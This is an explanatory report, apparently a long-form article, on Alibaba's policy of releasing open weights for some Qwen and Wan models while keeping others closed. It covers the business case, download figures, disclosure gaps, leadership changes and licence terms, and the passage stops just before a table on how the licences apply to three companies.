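# Alibaba's open-weights release policy for its Qwen and Wan models

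## What does Alibaba release, and why does it give models away?

Alibaba Group is a Chinese e-commerce and technology company based in Hangzhou. Its subsidiary Alibaba Cloud, the leading cloud provider in China, rents out computing power and software over the internet. Alibaba also develops two families of generative AI models. Qwen, short for Tongyi Qianwen, began with language models, which write text and computer code, and now includes models for images and sound. Wan, short for Tongyi Wanxiang, generates video. Since August 2023, Alibaba has let anyone download many of these models for free, while keeping others, including many of its strongest, for paying customers.

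The download consists mainly of weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine its output for a given input. Developers also call them parameters and state a model's size by counting them, so "7B" in a model's name means seven billion. Who can run a model depends largely on its size. At two bytes per weight, a common format, a 7B model takes up about 14 gigabytes and fits on a single good graphics card. A 235B model takes up about 470 gigabytes and needs a server with several data-centre chips.

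The developer of a closed model keeps its weights private. Customers pay to have their software send requests, through an API, to a model running on the provider's computers, and the provider can meter their use, refuse a customer or retire the model. A model has open weights when the public may download them, whatever conditions the licence sets. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines and alter it by further training, and the developer has no practical way to take the copy back.

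Alibaba's announcements describe these releases as open source, but the strict definition is more demanding. It requires license terms that let anyone use, study, change and share a system, along with whatever they need to do so. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief on Chinese open models (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), points out that many people think this includes the training data and training code, which few developers anywhere supply.

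Alibaba calls the largest and most capable model of a Qwen generation Max, as in Qwen3-Max. It has sold most Max models only as a hosted service, so its open releases up to August 2025 come mostly from the tiers below Max.

### The open releases, 2023 to 2025

Alibaba launched Tongyi Qianwen in April 2023 and published its first open model, Qwen-7B, that August, according to Alibaba (2025). At the time, China's large technology companies were still arguing over whether to open their models. Former members of Alibaba's model team credit the early commitment to two successive heads of Qwen's technical work, Zhou Chang and Lin Junyang, according to Cheng's *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead*, an English version of reporting by the Chinese outlet 36Kr.

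Alibaba then released Qwen2 on 7 June 2024 and Qwen2.5 on 19 September 2024. The largest open Qwen2.5 model had 72 billion parameters. In March 2025 Alibaba added QwQ-32B, which works through problems step by step and is based on the 32B version of Qwen2.5.

Alibaba released Qwen3 on 29 April 2025 as eight models, with 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters. The smallest can run on a phone. The largest uses a design called mixture of experts, which divides the parameters into groups and uses only some of them, 22 billion in this case, for each piece of text. This reduces the computation per word, but the machine must still hold all the parameters in memory. Alibaba also raised the number of languages in the training data from 29 to 119. In July 2025 it released Qwen3-Coder, an open programming model with 480 billion parameters, 35 billion of them active at a time.

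The video models came later, on 26 February 2025, when Alibaba announced four open models from its Wan2.1 series. Two generate video from a written description, one with 14 billion parameters and one with 1.3 billion. The other two, both with 14 billion, can also start from a still image and differ in resolution. Alibaba said the smallest model could generate a five-second clip at 480p, a low resolution, in about four minutes on a standard laptop.

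Alibaba followed with Wan2.2, a set of three models, on 29 July 2025. These models generate video by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. According to Alibaba Cloud (2025), the two larger models use one set of weights for the early steps, which set the scene's overall layout, and another for the late steps, which add detail and texture. Each of the two has 27 billion parameters but uses 14 billion at any step. The third model has 5 billion parameters and makes a five-second 720p clip in several minutes on one consumer graphics card.

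Alibaba releases a wider range of models than its Chinese rivals. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, start-ups with less computing power, each put most of their effort into a single flagship model. Meinhardt and colleagues attribute Alibaba's range of sizes and types to its in-house cloud business, which can support many models at once. The cloud business is also much of the reason Alibaba gives its models away.

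### The business case

Alibaba has publicly justified its open releases by their benefits to users. When it announced Wan2.1 in February 2025, it said that video models require immense computing power and data, and that open access "helps lower the barrier for more businesses to leverage AI". That is probably true, but it doesn't explain how Alibaba itself benefits.

Cheng explains how giving models away supports Alibaba's business. Developers can try a Qwen model without paying or signing anything. Some report faults and suggest improvements, and in the family's early days this feedback reached the Qwen team quickly enough to shape the next round of training. Because the models come in many sizes, a company or university can usually find one that suits its task and hardware. When an experiment becomes a product that customers expect to work at all hours, some organisations buy related services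 from Alibaba Cloud. The closed flagship models also underpin what the cloud division sells.

Alibaba uses its free models to find customers for its other services, an approach that Meinhardt and colleagues call indirect monetisation. It promotes Qwen to businesses as an "AI operating system" and names HP and AstraZeneca among its clients. Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen3 as the base for its flagship language model, which the Stanford researchers think may bring Alibaba Cloud commercial traffic from across Southeast Asia. Fortune's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026), a Bloomberg story, explains that more users can build more adapted versions, which attract more users, and that Alibaba encourages this by offering Qwen through its cloud in Southeast Asia and Africa.

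The weak point of this strategy is that free users may never pay Alibaba. Once someone has the weights, nothing technical ties them to the company. They can run the model on their own hardware or rent hardware from a competitor. Huawei, for instance, has marketed DeepSeek's models as part of its own cloud offering in South Africa and elsewhere in sub-Saharan Africa, and a rival cloud can do the same with any Qwen model whose licence permits it. Competitors can also build on the weights. When DeepSeek released its best-known product, the R1 reasoning model, in January 2025, it trained several smaller versions on top of Qwen2.5.

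Alibaba is better placed than most companies to survive giving its models away because, unlike DeepSeek, it owns a cloud where customers can run the models they download. But the whole argument depends on how many free users end up paying, and neither source has that figure. Cheng describes the financial value of openness as difficult to measure and compares Meta, which spent billions of dollars on its open Llama models without returns that are easy to find in its accounts. Meinhardt and colleagues also leave open how lucrative the strategy will be.

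The drawbacks are easier to see. By March 2026, a core team of slightly more than 100 people was trying to maintain both the range of open models and a competitive flagship. That month Lin Junyang announced his resignation, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, and other managers held an emergency meeting with the Qwen staff. Some employees asked why outside customers could easily buy computing power from Alibaba Cloud while the company's own model teams did not have enough. Zhou Jingren, the cloud division's chief technology officer, attributed the disparity to several historical factors and mentioned a broader plan, without details. The complaint points to a real trade-off, because Alibaba cannot rent out a chip while using it to train a free model. By August, TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* was reporting that Alibaba wanted to charge the heaviest users of its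 open models.

Alibaba also has motives other than money. Researchers gain standing abroad when others use their work, and each permissive release puts pressure on competitors to match it. Baidu, whose chief executive had long argued for proprietary models, opened its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025. The Chinese government has favoured open technology since at least its 2017 AI development plan, mostly by creating a supportive environment rather than by direct subsidy. These incentives apply to every Chinese developer, so they do little to explain why Alibaba in particular releases so much, and its cloud business is a better explanation.

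### How widely people use the models

In August 2026 Alibaba announced that it had released more than 460 open Qwen models and that users had downloaded them more than 3 billion times. It also said developers had made more than 300,000 derivative models by further training or altering published ones. News reports compared the 3 billion with 418 million downloads for Google and 227 million for Meta, but the three figures do not measure the same thing.

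The Google and Meta numbers come from Hugging Face, the main international platform for sharing open models, and cover its downloads in 2026. The 3 billion figure comes from an emailed statement by Alibaba. China Daily's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) describes it as a cumulative total across all platforms, including Alibaba's own ModelScope. Fortune reports that the 3 billion accumulated "in the past six months". The cumulative reading is more plausible, because Hugging Face counted 2.045 billion Qwen downloads from January to mid-August, and other platforms would have had to add about a billion or more for the total to reach 3 billion in six months.

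A fair comparison uses Hugging Face's count for all three companies:

| Downloads from Hugging Face in 2026, to mid-August | Millions | Qwen's multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 2,045 | – |
| Google | 418 | 4.9 |
| Meta | 227 | 9.0 |

Qwen leads by a wide margin by either count. Comparing Alibaba's own total with the figures for Google and Meta would exaggerate that lead, to about seven times Google's figure and thirteen times Meta's, because the totals were counted differently.

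The lead is also fairly recent. Qwen passed Meta's Llama as the most downloaded language model family on Hugging Face in September 2025. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which tracks about 1,500 of the main open language models, finds that Chinese models as a group overtook American ones in the summer of 2025.

Download counts don't show how many people use a model. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the platform counts every request for certain files, by default a small settings file, including requests that ask only for information about the file. A request can therefore count as a download even if no model weights are transferred. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* adds that the figures are not deduplicated by user, so an automated test that fetches the same model a thousand times adds a thousand downloads. The count misses use through an API, copies that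 people obtain elsewhere, and copies that a company makes on its own servers after downloading a model once. It also doesn't show whether anyone paid Alibaba.

Download totals can vary enormously with the counting method. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of Hugging Face's complete download history, counted 2.2 billion downloads for 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. That five-year total for the whole platform is barely more than Hugging Face now reports for Qwen alone in under eight months. Growth may explain part of the gap, but hardly all of it. Download figures are most useful for ranking model families counted by the same method, and are a poor estimate of how many people use them.

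Hugging Face counts 151,448 models derived from Qwen, about half of Alibaba's figure, and 82,506 derived from Google's models. According to the platform's report, as quoted by Constellation Research, 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives appeared each day through the first seven months of 2026. That pace is hard to reconcile with Alibaba's earlier claim of more than 100,000 Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face by February 2025. Hugging Face's total is at most about 51,000 higher than that. At 180 a day, those seven months would account for some 38,000 of the increase, leaving only about 13,000 for the other eleven months. Alibaba probably counts more generously than Hugging Face does, and many derivatives on either count are modest, such as compressed copies that fit on smaller machines. Still, steady growth of around 200 a day, regardless of launch weeks, is better evidence of regular use than the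 download total.

### What Alibaba does not disclose

Anyone who downloads Qwen3 can examine its weights, but they learn little about how Alibaba made them. The most detailed outside assessment comes from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which scores developers on 100 points of disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports an average score of 40, down from 58 a year earlier, although the criteria had also changed. Companies generally disclosed the least about training data and computing power. Alibaba, scored for the first time, ranked in the bottom half, according to Stanford (2025). The trade site Aigazine lists its score as 26.

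Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) records that seven companies submitted their own reports for the index. Alibaba did not, so Stanford's team compiled one from public documents. That report, Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report*, assesses Qwen3. Alibaba earned credit for stating the amount of training data, 36 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), for naming the stages of training, and for explaining which older Qwen models had produced artificial training text. It earned no credit on the sources of the rest of its training data. Its technical report mentions books, code and many "PDF-like documents" from which a Qwen model extracted trillions of tokens, but the Stanford team found no list of datasets and no account of what Alibaba had collected from the web or licensed from publishers. The team also found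 no information on the computing power, hardware, energy use or cost.

A user can test how Qwen3 behaves, but cannot check whether its training data included a particular copyrighted book, someone's personal information or the answers to the tests on which Alibaba reports high scores. Outsiders cannot reproduce the model either. The Stanford team gave Alibaba no credit for listing its public and third-party training data. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires such a list, so Qwen3 is not open source by that definition, however permissive its licence.

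Meinhardt and colleagues list Qwen3's code as open, but Stanford CRFM gave Alibaba zero for code access because it had published no code for training the model. Both can be right if Meinhardt and colleagues mean the code that runs a finished model, which reveals much less than the code that trains one.

Alibaba is no more forthcoming about Wan's training data. It announced that it had trained Wan2.2 on 65.6% more images and 83.2% more video than Wan2.1, but those figures don't show where the data came from. The *Wan* (2026) entry in the European Open Source AI Index, a database supported by the Dutch Research Council, records open weights but no description of data sources and no training code. The index's *QwQ-32B* entry also lacks a description of data sources.

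Alibaba sometimes doesn't release every version of a model's weights. Developers usually train a base model on a large amount of text, then teach it to follow instructions, and researchers often prefer to build on the base version. The European Open Source AI Index's *Qwen-Coder* (2026) entry lists only the version of the 480B Qwen3-Coder trained to follow instructions as available. Qwen is sixth from the end of the European Open Source AI Index (2026) list of 27 August, which appears to run from the most open systems to the least.

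## Which models has Alibaba kept closed, and has it kept its promises?

Alibaba also withholds entire models. Between January 2025 and November 2026, it launched at least ten that customers can use only as hosted services. It kept releasing the weights of other models during this period, once a day after launching a closed one. In the names below, "A3B" means that a mixture-of-experts model uses 3 billion of its parameters at a time.

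| Date | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Qwen2.5-Max | Closed |
| February 2025 | Wan2.1 | Open |
| April 2025 | Qwen3, up to 235B | Open |
| July 2025 | Qwen3-Coder, Wan2.2 | Open |
| 11 September 2025 | Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | Open |
| September 2025 | Qwen3-Max, Wan2.5 | Closed |
| About December 2025 | Wan2.6 | Closed |
| 16 February to 2 March 2026 | Qwen3.5, eight models from 0.8B to 397B | Open |
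| About 30 March to early April 2026 | Qwen3.5-Omni, Qwen3.6-Plus | Closed |
| By 3 April 2026 | Wan2.7 | Closed |
| 16 and 22 April 2026 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Qwen3.6-27B | Open |
| Before August 2026 | Qwen3.7-Max | Closed |
| July 2026 | Wan-Dancer | Open |
| 6 August 2026 | Wan3.0 (public test) | Closed |
| 7 August 2026 | Wan-Animate-2 | Open |
| 12 August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max (text-only version) | Open |
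| 14 August 2026 | Qwen3.8-27B | Open |
| By 22 September 2026 | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Open |
| 16 November 2026 | Qwen4-Max | Closed |
| 4 December 2026 | Qwen4-35B-A3B | Open |

When Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8 in August 2026, Qwen announced that it was opening a Max-class model "for the first time", which implies that every earlier Max model was closed. News reports often get this history wrong. Some call Qwen3-Max, or the later Qwen3.5-Omni, Alibaba's first closed model, although Alibaba had kept Qwen2.5-Max closed eight months before Qwen3-Max. Others imply that Alibaba opened all its earlier flagships. For example, Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, contrasts the new model with "earlier Qwen flagships".

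Some of the confusion may come from the word "flagship". When Alibaba launched Qwen3 in April 2025, the largest model was open, and the closed Qwen3-Max arrived five months later. Stan's contrast is fairer if "flagship" means the biggest model available on launch day, but Alibaba uses the Max name for its top tier.

The size of the largest open Qwen model has varied widely between generations. It had 397 billion parameters in Qwen3.5, 35 billion in Qwen3.6, 2.4 trillion in Qwen3.8 and, so far, 35 billion in Qwen4. Qwen's dated list of releases contains no Qwen3.7 model. Size is only a rough guide to ability, and Alibaba advertised the 27B Qwen3.6 model as offering "flagship-level coding". Still, a developer who planned around open Qwen models in 2026 could not have predicted whether the next generation would include a large one.

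### Wan after version 2.2

Alibaba opened its Wan2.1 and Wan2.2 video models but has since launched versions 2.5, 2.6, 2.7 and 3.0 only as hosted services. It released Wan2.1 in February 2025, an open editing model called Wan2.1-VACE in May, and Wan2.2 in July. By the time Wan2.2 came out, users had downloaded the Wan2.1 models more than 5.4 million times, according to Alibaba Cloud.

The most thorough check of this is Atlas Cloud's *Is Wan 3.0 Open Source?* (2026), which found 27 models on Hugging Face and six code repositories on GitHub when it reviewed Wan's official pages on 20 August 2026. None had a version number above 2.2. Atlas Cloud rents out access to hosted video models, so it benefits when readers conclude that they can't download the latest one. But anyone can repeat the check, and Wan's own model pages are consistent with it. On 7 August 2026, Alibaba published its newest character-animation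 model for download as Wan2.2-Animate-2-14B, even though Wan3.0 had opened for public testing the day before.

The check is useful because false claims about Wan are common. Atlas Cloud describes claims on web pages that Alibaba had released Wan3.0 under Apache 2.0 in April 2026, four months before the model was available in any form. It also describes a rumour that Alibaba had released part of Wan2.7 under pressure from users.

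Users who stay with the open models go without Wan3.0, which generates up to 30 seconds of video at once and can work from documents and slides as well as text, images, sound and video. According to 第一财经's *阿里视频大模型Wan3.0开启公测* (2026), a Chinese business report, the API price runs from 0.3 yuan per second at 480p to 1.2 yuan at 1080p, so a 30-second clip at 1080p costs 36 yuan. Alibaba formally launched the model on 24 August, and by September it ranked first for both text-to-video and video editing on the comparison site Artificial Analysis, as IT168's *阿里公布全模态模型新进展，Qwen4和下代视频模型均在训练中* (2026) reported from Alibaba's annual Apsara cloud conference.

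Alibaba has continued to open specialised Wan models. Wan-AI's *Wan-Dancer-14B*, released in July 2026, turns a piece of music and a picture of a person into a dance video. It first plans key frames for the whole track, then fills in the movement between them, which keeps a video of a minute or more coherent. *Wan-Animate-2* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model released in August that makes a pictured character copy the movements in another video. Both models carry the Apache 2.0 licence. Atlas Cloud concludes that Alibaba now earns money from its general video generators and gives away tools for particular jobs, and the releases since September 2025 support this. The free tools can also lead users back to Alibaba's other models. Wan-Animate-2 needs a written description of the starting picture, and its instructions suggest writing it with Qwen3.7-Plus, which is not on Qwen's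 list of open releases.

### Lin Junyang's departure and the turn to revenue

Lin Junyang, Qwen's technical lead, announced on X on 4 March 2026 that he was stepping down, two days after Alibaba released the weights of the last four Qwen3.5 models. He gave no reason. Yu Bowen, who led post-training (the later stages that shape how a trained model responds), resigned the same day, and the coding researcher Hui Binyuan had left in January, according to Caixin Global's *Alibaba's AI Model Chief Resigns* (2026).

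The available explanations for Lin's exit concern how Alibaba organised its researchers. In *Qwen AI Head's Departure Is Linked to Intense Internal Race, Insider Says* (Lu, 2026), an insider says that Alibaba had set Lin's team to compete with one under Steven Hoi, a scholar it had hired in 2025, and was about to add a third contender, Zhou Hao, from Google DeepMind. CnTechPost's *Alibaba CEO reaffirms open-source AI strategy after exec departures* (2026) focuses on a plan to split the Qwen team into several independent units, which had greatly reduced the number of people Lin managed. Executives admitted at an internal meeting that they had communicated the plan poorly. The two accounts are compatible, and neither attributes Lin's exit to a dispute over open weights.

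Eddie Wu, the chief executive, approved the resignation on 5 March. In an email to staff that day, which Lu quotes, he wrote that Alibaba would "continue to adhere to its open-source model strategy". CnTechPost reported that the company was meanwhile trying to work out how its open releases affected API sales.

Alibaba had reason to worry. Qwen led the world in downloads, but Lu found no Qwen model among the five most used in late February on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' paid and free requests to many companies' models. In the first half of 2025, Alibaba Cloud had 27% of China's AI cloud market, while ByteDance's Volcano Engine had 49.2%. Alibaba hopes its free models will bring in cloud customers, but any customers they had brought in were not enough to make it the market leader in China.

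A series of reorganisations followed. In March Alibaba created a business group called Alibaba Token Hub, named after the units API customers pay for. *外卖翻篇，阿里把钱砸向AI* (王, 2026), a Chinese analysis of the company's accounts, describes this as the moment when Alibaba's AI effort turned to selling tokens. In June Alibaba merged its main model team into a new division, Token Foundry, under Wu's direct control. Zhou Jingren, who had been running Qwen since Lin left, became chief scientist and moved to longer-term research. *周靖人走下主舞台* (正见TrueView, 2026), a column on these changes, argues that the company's priority had shifted from building the best model to making the most money from one.

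The closed releases of that spring seem to fit this account. Within about a month of Lin's resignation, Alibaba launched Qwen3.5-Omni, which handles sound and video as well as text, and Qwen3.6-Plus, both without weights. But Alibaba did not simply switch from open to closed when Lin left. It had kept Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max closed while he led the technical work, and it opened its largest model ever five months after he left. A growing interest in revenue probably influenced the decisions of 2026, but Alibaba had always reserved some of its best models for paying customers.

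### Qwen3.8-Max

Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max in July 2026, two days after Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3, a very large open model. Alibaba fully launched Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August and said it would publish the weights the following week (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*). The timing suggests that Alibaba, which calls Qwen the world's leading open model family, did not want a much smaller company to hold the top position among open models. But this evidence is circumstantial, and Alibaba may have decided to open the model before Kimi K3 appeared.

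Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max on 12 August under a custom licence. The model has 2.4 trillion parameters and uses 95 billion at a time. At two bytes per weight, it takes up about 4.8 terabytes, ten times as much as the largest Qwen3 model. Running it requires a cluster of data-centre chips, which is feasible for a cloud company or a well-funded laboratory but for few individuals.

This was a strong model to give away. It scored 67.7 on SWE-bench Pro, which tests whether a model can solve problems in real software projects, up from 60.6 for Qwen3.7-Max. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2 and its Claude Fable 5 scored 80.0. On DeepSWE, another programming test, Qwen's score rose from 21.6 to 56.6. These are Qwen's own figures. 字母榜's *Qwen新1号位首次亮相，刘大一恒能否顶住压力？* (2026) reports that the model ranked first on Artificial Analysis for agents, which carry out tasks in several steps,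 but only seventh for general intelligence.

What Alibaba published is not quite what it sells. Qwen describes the hosted Qwen3.8-Max as an official version "based on" the downloadable model, with more features:

| | Download | Hosted Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Text only | Text and images |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Always on | User can turn it off |
| Context length | 262,144 tokens, extendable to about 1 million | 1 million tokens by default |
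| Alibaba's built-in tools | No | Yes |

Context length is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Users can make up for some of these differences by extending the context, connecting their own tools and choosing a lower level of reasoning to save time. They cannot easily make the model read images, which matters for work with scanned documents, charts or screenshots of software. It is also unclear whether the test results on the download page apply to the download, because Qwen lists them under the name of the hosted version, Qwen3.8-Max. Most of the tests use text, so the download may well do about as well, but it would be sensible to check before relying on it.

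Alibaba also updates the hosted model, and by late September a new version had raised its Artificial Analysis score from 40 to 45. IT168 reports that Qwen3.8-Max largely produced this improvement itself, by building training data and running experiments for more than a month without human involvement. Customers of the hosted service can get such an update by using the new version, but copies of the August weights do not change.

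Opening the weights does not appear to have hurt sales. At Apsara on 22 September, Liu Dayiheng, the new head of Qwen's language models, said that in its first two months Qwen3.8-Max had brought in 8.5 times more revenue from real users than the previous generation, and that token use had grown twelvefold, according to 北京商报's *云栖搭台 阿里AI等爆款* (2026). Alibaba did not give the underlying figures. A better model would have sold more anyway, and it might have sold even more with its weights closed. Still, the growth suggests that some customers will pay for a model they can download, at least when it is this difficult to run.

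### Qwen4-Max and the first open Qwen4 model

Alibaba nevertheless kept the next flagship closed. Qwen4-Max, launched on 16 November 2026, has the same number of parameters, 2.4 trillion, and can read text, images and video. Alibaba's published results were uneven. Stan reports that the model scored 75.7 on one version of DeepSWE, just ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 74.2, but 48.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, against 59.6 for Opus 5.5 and 67.2 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1.

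Those scores weaken the idea that competition from Moonshot explains Alibaba's decisions. Kimi K3.1 is also open, so Alibaba faced much the same pressure in November as in July but responded differently. Money is a more plausible motive. The division that includes Alibaba's model laboratory and its AI apps made an adjusted loss of 10.5 billion yuan on revenue of 4.4 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026. 王 attributes the loss to spending on AI development and the cost of running the Qwen app. Keeping the weights closed prevents other cloud providers from selling Qwen4-Max. Alibaba hasn't used this to raise the price. Overseas customers pay $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, a quarter less than Alibaba charged for Qwen3.8-Max at launch. There has also been talk of pressure from Beijing.

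On 4 December Alibaba released the weights of a much smaller model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, under Apache 2.0. Its 35 billion parameters take up about 70 gigabytes, and compressed copies take less, so it can run on a powerful workstation. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reports that it accepts images and video as well as text, handles more than a million tokens without modification and lets users switch off its reasoning. In these respects it is more complete than the much larger Qwen3.8 download.

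### Promises and outcomes

In July 2025 Ye Jieping, a vice-president of Alibaba Cloud, said that Qwen had achieved "full-scale and full-modality open-sourcing", according to China Daily's *Alibaba Cloud ramps up efforts in open-source AI* (2025). If Ye meant that Alibaba had opened its models of every size and type, the claim was false at the time, because Qwen2.5-Max had been closed for six months. It was closer to the truth if Ye meant only that Alibaba offered some open model in a wide range of sizes and for each type of material, but few listeners would guess from Ye's words that the top tier was missing. The claim has since become less accurate, because Alibaba also kept Qwen3-Max and Qwen3.5-Omni closed.

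Wu's promise in his March 2026 email is harder to judge because he named no model, size, licence or date. Alibaba has released open models in every season since, including its largest, so he can say that the strategy continues. But he could have said the same if Qwen3.8-Max had stayed closed, as long as Alibaba kept releasing a few small models. Probably only ending open releases altogether would clearly break the promise.

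Later statements from the company are no more binding. Liu praised open source at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen on 3 November 2026. According to *刘大一恒谈AI开源* (刘, 2026), he recalled training the first 7B Qwen model and releasing it with his team, and said that openness gives people everywhere the right to take part in creating AI. Thirteen days later, Alibaba launched the closed Qwen4-Max. Liu had not promised to open it, but anyone who took his speech as a guide to the next release would have been misled.

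Wu did not mention open weights in his opening remarks on the 19 November earnings call, as printed in 中财网's *阿里巴巴电话会* (2026). He presented Qwen4-Max as one of the world's leading models, said Alibaba's AI products were now earning at a rate of more than $10 billion a year, and repeated a target of $100 billion in annual cloud revenue from outside customers by 2030. In September, he had told the Apsara conference that intelligence was becoming a commodity produced at scale.

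Alibaba does better when it promises something specific. On 3 August it said that it would publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max the following week and also open Qwen3.8-27B. It released Qwen3.8-Max on 12 August and Qwen3.8-27B on 14 August. Alibaba met the commitment for the large model as Zhang reported it, which was "next week", although some accounts say "within a week", which would make the release two days late. However, the downloadable version of Qwen3.8-Max cannot read images, while the hosted version can.

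It is not yet clear whether Alibaba will fully keep its November promise. On the day of the Qwen4-Max launch, 钛媒体's *阿里正式发布Qwen4* reported that Alibaba would release the small and medium-sized Qwen4 models one after another. The first came eighteen days later. Alibaba's past releases are too inconsistent to show how many more to expect. It released the weights of eight Qwen3.5 models in two weeks, but of only two Qwen3.6 models.

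## What do the licences allow and forbid?

Anyone may download the weights Alibaba publishes, but the licence determines how they may use them. Since 2023 Alibaba has released Qwen models under at least seven sets of terms, six of which it wrote. The differences matter most to companies that want to sell something built on a model, and hardly at all to someone experimenting at home.

### Alibaba's own terms, 2023 and 2024

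Alibaba released its first open Qwen models under Alibaba Cloud's *Tongyi Qianwen License Agreement 2023*, dated 3 August. People could use, copy, alter and distribute the models without charge, even commercially. A company whose product had more than 100 million monthly active users had to ask Alibaba for a separate licence. This clause mostly affected very large internet companies.

A less conspicuous clause, which probably affected more people, barred users from using the model or its output to improve any other large language model, unless that model was derived from Qwen. A laboratory could train Qwen further, for example, but could not use Qwen's answers to train Meta's Llama. A user who broke the terms could lose the licence and would then have to delete the model. Anyone who sued claiming that the model or its output infringed their intellectual property lost the licence automatically.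 Chinese law governed the agreement, and the courts of Hangzhou, Alibaba's home city, had exclusive jurisdiction. Alibaba was still using these terms for the 72B version of Qwen2 in June 2024.

Some models had stricter terms. Alibaba Cloud's *Tongyi Qianwen RESEARCH LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2023), dated 30 November, allowed only research and evaluation, so even a one-person business needed permission for commercial use. In September 2024 Qwen (2024) put the 3B version of Qwen2.5 under a later research licence.

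The 72B version of Qwen2.5 came with Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen License Agreement 2024* (2024). Alibaba kept the limit of 100 million users but dropped the ban on improving other models. Instead, developers who made available a model trained using Qwen or its output had to display "Built with Qwen" or "Improved using Qwen" in the model's documentation. A small company could therefore sell a product based on the 72B model without asking Alibaba for permission, but not one based on the 3B model. In 2026, Alibaba again gave a larger model a more generous licence than a smaller one.

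### Apache 2.0

Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025 under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence (Willison, 2025, *Qwen 3 offers a case study*). It has used the same licence for Wan2.1, Wan2.2, Qwen3.5, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen4-35B-A3B. Apache 2.0 doesn't limit users or revenue, and no type of business needs special permission. For example, a cloud company can charge customers for access to Qwen3.8-27B without paying Alibaba.

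The conditions apply mainly to people who pass the model on. They must include a copy of the licence, keep the existing copyright notices and mark any files they have changed. The licence provides no warranty and no general right to use Alibaba's trademarks. Someone who brings a patent case over the model loses their patent licence for it but keeps the copyright licence, which is a milder consequence than under Alibaba's own early licences.

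Developers can also publish altered versions under different terms. In June 2026 the company DeepReinforce released Ornith-1.0, a family of programming models built on Qwen3.5 and Google's Gemma 4, under the MIT licence, another short permissive licence. Willison (2026), in *64 posts tagged "qwen"*, saw no conflict with the licences of the underlying models.

### The two custom licences of 2026

Alibaba returned to custom licences on 12 August 2026, when it first released the weights of a Max-class model. Two weeks later it used a second one, the Qwen Community License 1.0, for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 125 billion parameters, uses 6 billion at a time and previews Qwen4's design. One user asked on the model's Hugging Face page why it wasn't licensed under Apache 2.0.

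Both licences resemble the MIT licence with extra conditions:

| Condition | Qwen3.8-Max License | Qwen Community License 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Credit to the model | Above 100 million monthly users or $20 million monthly revenue | Same thresholds; the name must be prominent in the user interface |
| Separate licence for Model as a Service and "AI Work Assistant" businesses | Above $50 million revenue in any 12 consecutive months | At any revenue |
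| Internal use | Exempt from the separate licence | Exempt, if no outsider gets the model, its outputs or its capabilities |

In the Community License, Qwen defines Model as a Service as giving third parties access to a language model, or to further training of it, with "meaningful control over the inputs, parameters, or training data". Selling API access to Flash-Next is the obvious example. Relaying requests to a model that someone else hosts does not count, so a service such as OpenRouter needs no licence to do this, but the company hosting the model does need one.

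An AI Work Assistant is a standalone product designed mainly for AI-assisted coding or office work. Qwen's examples are Qoder and QwenWork, both Alibaba products, and the clause looks designed to stop others from building rivals to them on free Qwen weights. The definition excludes single-purpose tools (such as translators), assistants for other fields (such as shopping), and AI features inside products with another main purpose.

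The definition of Model as a Service is less clear for ordinary chatbots. A customer who types a question into a shop's chatbot controls the input, so on a literal reading the shop might need a licence. Alibaba probably did not intend this. The licence explicitly excludes the shopping assistant of Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace, from counting as an AI Work Assistant. That exclusion would achieve little if the same product counted as Model as a Service.

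The Community License requires a company to get permission before using Flash-Next for any commercial purpose if "the licensee or any of its affiliates" runs either type of business. For example, a retailer whose sister company sells a coding assistant would need a licence to put Flash-Next into its shopping chatbot, even though a retailer without that sister company would not. The internal-use exemption would let the retailer's staff use the model for their own work. But the exemption also requires the outputs to stay inside the company, so it might not cover a letter to a customer drafted with Flash-Next.

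It is unclear whose revenue counts towards the Max licence's $50 million threshold. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0* (2026) and Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026) both describe the test as the "aggregate revenue" of the business. Vercel, which runs a gateway to many companies' models for developers, tells its customers that the rule covers model providers "earning more than 50 million US dollars". But *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* (2026), from the education company DeepLearning.AI, applies the threshold to services and coding assistants built on the model.

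If total revenue counts, a big cloud company needs a licence as soon as it starts hosting the model. If only revenue from the hosted model counts, the company could build a $50 million hosting business before needing one. The word "aggregate" fits the first reading better, as does the precedent of Moonshot's Kimi K3 licence, which came out a few weeks earlier. According to *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (周, 2026), a Chinese analysis of these licences, Moonshot counts the total revenue of the company and its affiliates, with a threshold of $20 million over any 12 consecutive months. It is still unclear whether Alibaba also counts affiliates, so a hosting company near the limit would be wise to ask for a written answer.

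### How the terms apply to three companies

The table shows which of three hypothetical companies need Alibaba's permission: a start-up that earns $5 million a year from a coding assistant, a company that earns $60 million a year from hosting models for others, and a bank whose staff use a model internally.
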